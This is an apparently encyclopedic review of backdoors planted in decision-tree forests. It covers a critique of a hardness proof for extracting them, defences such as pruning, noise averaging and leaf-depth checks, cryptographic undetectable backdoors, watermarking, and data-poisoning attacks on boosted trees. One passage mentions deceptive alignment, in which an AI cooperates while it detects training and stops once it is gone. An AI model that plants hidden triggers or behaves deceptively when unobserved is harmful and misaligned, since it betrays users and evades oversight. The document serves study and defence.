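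Suppose $\Sigma'$ contains every joint path that leads to "True", the search starts from any assignment of the variables, and every variable may change. Then a suitable $x'$ exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for this extraction step would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

### Where the proof falls short

The proof doesn't work if the defender has the suspected joint paths as a list, which the practical method produces. This objection is an inference from the paper's definitions, not a published result.

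Each joint path allows a certain range for each feature. To follow it, a training example must change exactly those features whose values lie outside their ranges:

$$d(x,\sigma) = \big|\{\, i : x_i \notin R_i(\sigma) \,\}\big|$$

where $R_i(\sigma)$ is the range that joint path $\sigma$ allows for feature $i$. The defender can compute this number for every training example and every listed path, and keep the pairs where it is at most $m$. That takes polynomial time. The MNIST test had at most 100 suspected paths, 60,000 training images and 784 pixels, which makes fewer than five billion comparisons. An ordinary computer can do that in minutes at most, but the published extraction took between six and nine hours.

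The translation from 3-SAT avoids this shortcut only because its list is so long. Each clause tree has three paths to "True", so $n$ clauses give up to $3^n$ joint paths, or more than $10^{19}$ for 40 clauses. Writing them down takes exponential time, but a valid translation has to run in polynomial time.

The natural repair is to give the forest itself in place of the list, and let $\Sigma'$ mean all its joint paths with label $y$. But $m$ is fixed in the theorem, and here it would have to grow with the formula, because the translation lets every variable change. If $m$ were fixed at three, a defender could try every set of three features and every range between the forest's thresholds in polynomial time, though this would still be slow on MNIST, which has about 80 million sets of three pixels.

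Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, prove a closely related result for features with two values. For any fixed $k$, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether changing at most $k$ features alters a model's answer. The time grows steeply with $k$, and they show that this growth is probably unavoidable for forests.

With both repairs, the problem is whether someone can change at most $m$ features of an input so that the forest returns a chosen label. This is NP-complete, but it is essentially the evasion problem that Kantchelian and colleagues had already studied. They proved, also by a translation from 3-SAT, that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is any input to which a tree ensemble gives a chosen label. Huang and colleagues argue that their problem is different because $x'$ must also follow a path in a given set. But the problem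 is easy if that set is a short list, and if the set is complete, the condition requires nothing beyond the right label. The repaired problem also has no particular connection with backdoors, since it can be just as hard for a forest that nobody has tampered with.

### Stronger results from work on explanations

The theorem doesn't cover the exact search, which means determining whether some rule holds for all inputs. Even checking one proposed rule requires ruling out every possible exception.

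Researchers who study explanations of forests have worked on almost the same question. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), Bassan, Amir and colleagues ask whether a given set of an input's feature values is enough to guarantee the forest's answer. Checking this is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where a single counterexample quickly refutes a false claim, but nobody knows a short proof for every true one. Finding the smallest such set of features is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that most researchers believe contains harder problems than NP does. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) had already stated this second result, but Bassan and colleagues report a gap in its proof and give a new proof.

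Ordyniak and colleagues study the kind of rule that the exact method looks for, which they call a global abductive explanation. For forests, finding the shortest one is coNP-hard, even if the rule and each tree are limited to a constant size. Together, these results give stronger support than the paper's own theorem for the claim that exact extraction is harder than planting.

Bassan and colleagues show that checking a guarantee takes polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, because a computer can go through the combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations, which is manageable, but a hundred such trees have $10^{300}$, which is too many to check.

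However, these are worst-case results, and solvers often do much better on real forests. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, prove that it is hard to decide whether a set of features is a minimal explanation of a forest's answer, meaning that the set guarantees the answer but would not if any feature were removed. They also compute such explanations for forests of 100 trees on 32 datasets, and on all but three the average time was under a second per input on an ordinary laptop.

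A defender could run such a tool on a suspicious input. The trigger alone guarantees the planted label, so it should contain at least one minimal explanation, though the tool might return a different one. The trees in these experiments were three to eight levels deep. Huang and colleagues used single trees with 20 levels on their larger datasets, and forests that deep could take much longer to analyze.

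### What the running times show

Huang and colleagues also point to their measurements, in which extraction always took longer than planting:

| Dataset | Extraction, black-box rule (seconds) | Ratio to planting time | Extraction, white-box rule (seconds) | Ratio to planting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5.3 | 45 | 19.4 | 346 |
| Breast Cancer | 439 | 288 | 507 | 909 |
| Cod-RNA | 1,276 | 3.3 | 1,637 | 33 |
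| MNIST | 23,144 | 1.5 | 31,251 | 17 |
| Sensorless | 1,741 | 1.7 | 1,803 | 10 |
| Malware | 12,065 | 9.4 | 13,378 | 27 |

If the difference came from a gap between polynomial and exponential time, the ratio of extraction time to planting time should grow with the size of the problem. The largest ratios are on the two smallest datasets, and the smallest is on MNIST, where planting by retraining was very slow. The six datasets differ in too many ways to test this properly, and Huang and colleagues did not time extraction on forests of increasing size. But even the slowest extraction finished in under nine hours, which is a short time for checking a security product.

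Huang and colleagues conclude from the theorem and the timings that the planted rules are stealthy. The rules would be stealthy only if the forests an attacker actually produces were hard to inspect, which is the kind of guarantee that designers of cryptographic backdoors aim for. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because its proof only shows that forests encoding logic puzzles are hard to inspect.

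The planting methods may make the planted rules easy to find. In each successfully altered tree, one feature in one range is enough to force the planted label. A defender can search for such ranges in polynomial time, one tree at a time, by comparing every range between neighbouring thresholds with every path. If a forest of 100 trees contains a rule with three features, then for each of those features the defender would find 17 trees in which the same narrow range forces the same label.

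On MNIST that pattern would probably stand out, because a single pixel rarely decides the output of a normally trained tree. On Iris it might not, since petal width often decides the label anyway. A trigger with dozens of features would also be harder to see, because each feature would appear in only a few trees. Huang and colleagues did not try this kind of scan, and an attacker who expected one could try to disguise the edits.

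## What the work means for checking models, and how it was received

A company that receives a forest from a vendor will normally test its accuracy, but that test can't reveal a well-planted rule. The company has to inspect the trees, check how the vendor made them, or watch the forest's inputs.

### Pruning the trees

Many users prune their trees to remove branches that fit noise in the training data. Huang and colleagues tested whether pruning would also remove a planted rule. They used reduced error pruning, which replaces a branch by a single leaf with the branch's most common label and keeps the change if accuracy on clean validation data does not fall.

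White-box rules survived pruning completely, with a trigger accuracy of 1.000 on all six datasets. For black-box rules, trigger accuracy was 0.886 on Sensorless, 0.948 on MNIST, 0.956 on Iris, 0.991 on Breast Cancer and 1.000 on the other two. Clean accuracy was at least as high as in the main experiment. On Cod-RNA it rose from 0.961 to 1.000. That increase is too large for pruning to explain, and Huang, Zhao and Huang don't comment on it.

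Huang and colleagues explain that white-box edits tend to sit above the leaves, so pruning them would also remove branches that clean inputs need. That makes sense when there are many labels, but three of the datasets have only two. On those, the published algorithm places an edit only above a branch whose leaves all carry the same wrong label. Pruning could replace both the edit and the branch with one leaf, and almost all clean inputs would still get the same label.

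Perhaps their code pruned a branch only if validation accuracy rose. A planted leaf that no validation example reaches would always survive, because removing it would not change that accuracy. If the code had also pruned when accuracy stayed the same, the results might have been very different.

Bachl and colleagues had instead pruned leaves that clean data seldom or never reaches. Huang and colleagues cite that work but did not test its defence, which looks better suited to white-box edits. The planted leaf covers a narrow range of one feature, so few clean inputs should reach it. A user could delete the leaf, however high in the tree it sits, and let the neighbouring branch take over. This would work less well if the trigger used a yes-or-no feature, because many ordinary inputs would share the planted value.

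### What an auditor needs

An auditor might want to flag triggered inputs as they arrive, decide whether a forest has a backdoor, or recover the trigger. Flagging inputs doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it does nothing until an attack begins. Checking the forest for a backdoor is most useful before anyone deploys it. Recovering the trigger gives the user the most, since they can then also search old records for past attacks.

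The Liverpool extraction procedure recovers the trigger, but it needs the full description of every tree, clean training data and a sample that already contains triggered inputs. A customer who can only query a forest on the vendor's server has no access to the trees. A customer who buys a packaged detector may have the trees but not the training data. A customer who uploaded a dataset and got a forest back has both, and neither planting method alters the customer's own copy of the data. But even this customer may have no triggered inputs before the first attack.

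A customer who has the data could also more simply train another forest. In *Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues trained an ordinary forest in about two seconds on datasets of up to 20,000 examples. Outsourcing makes more sense for a large neural network, because the computing power to train one is expensive. With forests, customers are more likely to depend on the vendor's data or expertise, and those who do are less able to run the extraction.

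### Backdoors that rest on cryptography

For some neural networks, there is a much stronger argument that nobody can detect a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a dishonest provider. The provider can later tell any customer how to change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

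One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes its output if the signature is valid. Someone who reads the code can see that it contains a signature check, but can't feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

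Their other construction hides the backdoor from people who have the complete model and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret to an input flips the network's output. Distinguishing such a network from one without a backdoor would be at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They give a similar construction for another simple kind of network, using a different assumption.

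This is a better basis for stealth than NP-completeness because it applies to the networks the attacker actually makes. The guarantee still depends on the unproven assumption that there is no fast method for solving the lattice problems.

The proofs of complete undetectability don't cover decision trees. An attacker could attach the signature check to a forest, but an auditor would then find code that isn't a tree. A rule in the Liverpool format also has no secret key. Anyone who sees a triggered input next to its original can copy the change, as they can with the random-features backdoor.

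Goldwasser and colleagues also consider neutralising a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers. They warn that this fails if the trigger changes the input by much more than the noise does. White-box edits might still be vulnerable, because the ranges they check are so narrow. Suppose an edited tree checks whether a feature lies between 0.69 and 0.71. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would leave a value of 0.7 inside that range only about one time in six. The attacker could widen the range, but more ordinary inputs would then get the planted label. Huang and colleagues did not test this defence, and adding noise makes little sense for features such as a job title.

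### Checking how the vendor made the forest

A vendor can digitally sign a model file so that the buyer can confirm where it came from and that nobody has altered it since. This would expose an intruder who edited the trees on their way to the buyer, but not a vendor who planted the rule before signing.

A proof that the vendor ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data would be more informative. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic protocols for this, but they take the vendor considerably more work than the training itself. Their random-features backdoor would still pass, because the attacker follows the algorithm exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. The customer therefore has to supply those numbers or verify that they are random.

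Both Liverpool methods would fail such a check, because one edits the finished trees and the other adds examples after each tree has drawn its training sample. For a forest, the customer could check without cryptography by choosing the random seed, repeating the training with the same software and comparing the trees, but a customer who can do that has little need for the vendor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the harder case of a provider who contributes expertise as well as computing power. If someone has already poisoned the agreed dataset, a model trained faithfully on it will still learn from the poisoned examples.

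### Detecting a trigger from the depth of a leaf

Flagging a triggered input can be far easier than recovering the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model $f$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a second model $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
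4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

Here a trigger is one complete input, whereas in the Liverpool work it is a set of feature values that many inputs can share. The trigger must be chosen at random in the second step, because hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose it.

For a single decision tree with yes-or-no features and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches. A leaf at depth $d$ receives a fraction $2^{-d}$ of all inputs. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches depth 20 or more is therefore at most $1000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%.

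Now let $d$ be the depth that the trigger reaches in the original tree and $d^*$ the depth it reaches in the backdoored one. The inputs that end at the same two leaves as the trigger make up at least $2^{-(d+d^*)}$ of all inputs, and the trees disagree on every one of them. Since the attacker may change at most a share $\varepsilon$,

$$d + d^* \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-50}$ and the trigger reached depth 19 or less in the original tree, it must reach depth 31 or more in the backdoored one. A defender who rejects every input that goes deeper than 25 would catch nearly all triggers and reject very few ordinary inputs. This check takes no longer than classifying the input.

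All of this is consistent with the claim that extraction is hard. Here the defender is given the suspicious input, so doesn't have to find the trigger, and there is only one tree. A planted rule in a single tree is also easy to recover, since its paths can be checked one by one. Extraction becomes hard with many trees because their paths can combine in so many ways.

The depth check also doesn't apply directly to real forests. When features are continuous, two tests can pick out a tiny range, so a white-box edit can isolate very few inputs while making the tree only two levels deeper. The amount of clean data that reaches the same leaf would probably be a better measure, and it is close to the pruning criterion of Bachl and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues suspect that methods like theirs would work for other models that give a constant answer within each region of the input space, perhaps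 even when inputs aren't uniform.

They also have a more general defence for any class of models that a computer can learn efficiently. The defender labels small random samples with the suspect model, trains a new model on each sample, and lets the new models vote on the suspicious input. If the backdoor affects few enough inputs, most samples will miss it, so the vote will differ from the suspect model's answer when the input triggers the backdoor. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no such defence exists for arbitrary circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the backdoor.

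Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because of an analogy with deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates while it detects signs of training and stops when they are gone. They see a flaw in the analogy because their attacker must work with a randomly chosen trigger, whereas behaviour that arises from a model's architecture and training data has no such restriction.

### Planting a pattern to prove ownership

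A planted pattern can also protect the person who trained the model. Researchers had already used backdoors as watermarks in neural networks, so that owners could recognise stolen copies. Calzavara and colleagues describe their method, released in 2024 and published at a database conference in 2025, as the first watermarking scheme designed for tree ensembles. Neither version cites the Liverpool paper, which shows how to plant a chosen behaviour in a forest but does not propose watermarking.

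The owner picks a secret string of zeros and ones, one per tree, and a random sample of the training data. Trees with a zero must classify every example correctly, and trees with a one must get every example wrong. The training procedure increases the weight of these examples until every tree does this. To prove ownership, the owner gives the string and the sample to a judge, who runs the sample through the suspected copy and compares each tree's answers with the string.

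The watermark reduced accuracy only slightly when half the digits were set to one and the sample contained 2% of the training data. The largest loss in any test was about two percentage points. The scheme assumes that the thief doesn't modify the forest, which Calzavara and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

An auditor could mistake such a watermark for an attack. On the owner's secret examples, half the trees vote for the wrong label, and the Liverpool detection score flags that kind of disagreement as suspicious. But these are real, unaltered examples, and nobody can use them to control the model's answers on other inputs.

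A thief might try to claim the forest by inventing another string and finding inputs that fit it. Calzavara and colleagues prove that finding such inputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Like Huang and colleagues, they turn each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a small tree. A string of all zeros requires every tree to give the right label, so they don't need extra trees to turn a majority vote into a unanimous one. Their problem also starts from the forest, so it avoids the exponentially long list of joint paths that undermines Huang and colleagues' proof.

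They did not rely on the theorem alone. They generated ten random strings and used Z3, a widely used SMT solver, to look for fitting inputs near real test examples. Features ran from 0 to 1, and a limit set how far any feature could move. The results differed a great deal between datasets:

- On breast cancer data, the forged sample never exceeded 14% of the size of the owner's, even when features could move by 0.9. For most attempts, the solver found no fitting input.
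- On ijcnn1, a dataset with 22 features, the forged sample was only 1% of the owner's size with a limit of 0.1. With a limit of 0.3, a single string already took more than four hours. This forest had over twice as many leaves as the other two.
- On images of the digits 2 and 6, the solver could forge a sample as large as the owner's once pixels could move by 0.7 or more. The images were visibly distorted, and an ordinary forest classified only 62% of them correctly, compared with 99% of the owner's.

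On the digits, then, the poor quality of the forged images protected the forest, rather than the difficulty of the problem. The solver handled 90 trees there but had difficulty with 80 larger ones on ijcnn1. The difficulty of searching for planted rules is likely to vary too, and may depend more on the size of the trees and the exact question than on the complexity class.

### Released code and later attacks

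Huang and colleagues released their code in a public repository called EKiML, short for embedding knowledge into a machine-learning model. Others can use it to investigate apparent inconsistencies between the printed algorithm and the results, such as the small number of edits on Cod-RNA and the survival of two-label rules after pruning.

Later experiments have mostly been on boosted trees and the poisoned-dataset attack that Huang and colleagues did not test. An attacker who only contributes data can't check whether the trained model follows the rule.

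Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, found that the success of a backdoor attack depends heavily on the dataset. They attacked boosted trees and neural networks trained on two insurance datasets. For the model that predicted health insurance claims, adding one example to about 11,000 roughly halved the predicted claim for that example. The fraud detector was much harder to attack. When they varied the features outside the trigger, so that the added examples were not identical, the attack on the boosted trees failed even with 1,000 examples added to about 12,000. None of the attacks noticeably changed the models' general performance.

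They suggest that rare values, such as an uncommon city or disease, made the health model easier to attack. The boosted fraud detector also became far easier to backdoor when they made it much more complex. Kühlem and colleagues add that an attacker must be able to produce the trigger in real life, a practical difficulty that the random rules in the Liverpool tests leave out. A customer can't change their age to suit a backdoor, and a false statement could invalidate the contract.

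Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) had more consistent success in *CatBack*. Their attack adds a trigger, a small calculated change that can alter both numerical and categorical features, to some of the training examples. Because the calculation doesn't work on trees, they designed the trigger on a neural network and then trained XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree system, on the poisoned data. With 1% of the data poisoned, over 90% of triggered inputs got the attacker's label on each of the five datasets, and accuracy on clean inputs barely changed.

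Tajalli and colleagues compared their attack with two earlier ones, neither from Liverpool. One sets some features to fixed random values within their normal ranges, much like the random rules Huang and colleagues planted. It succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on every dataset when used on XGBoost.
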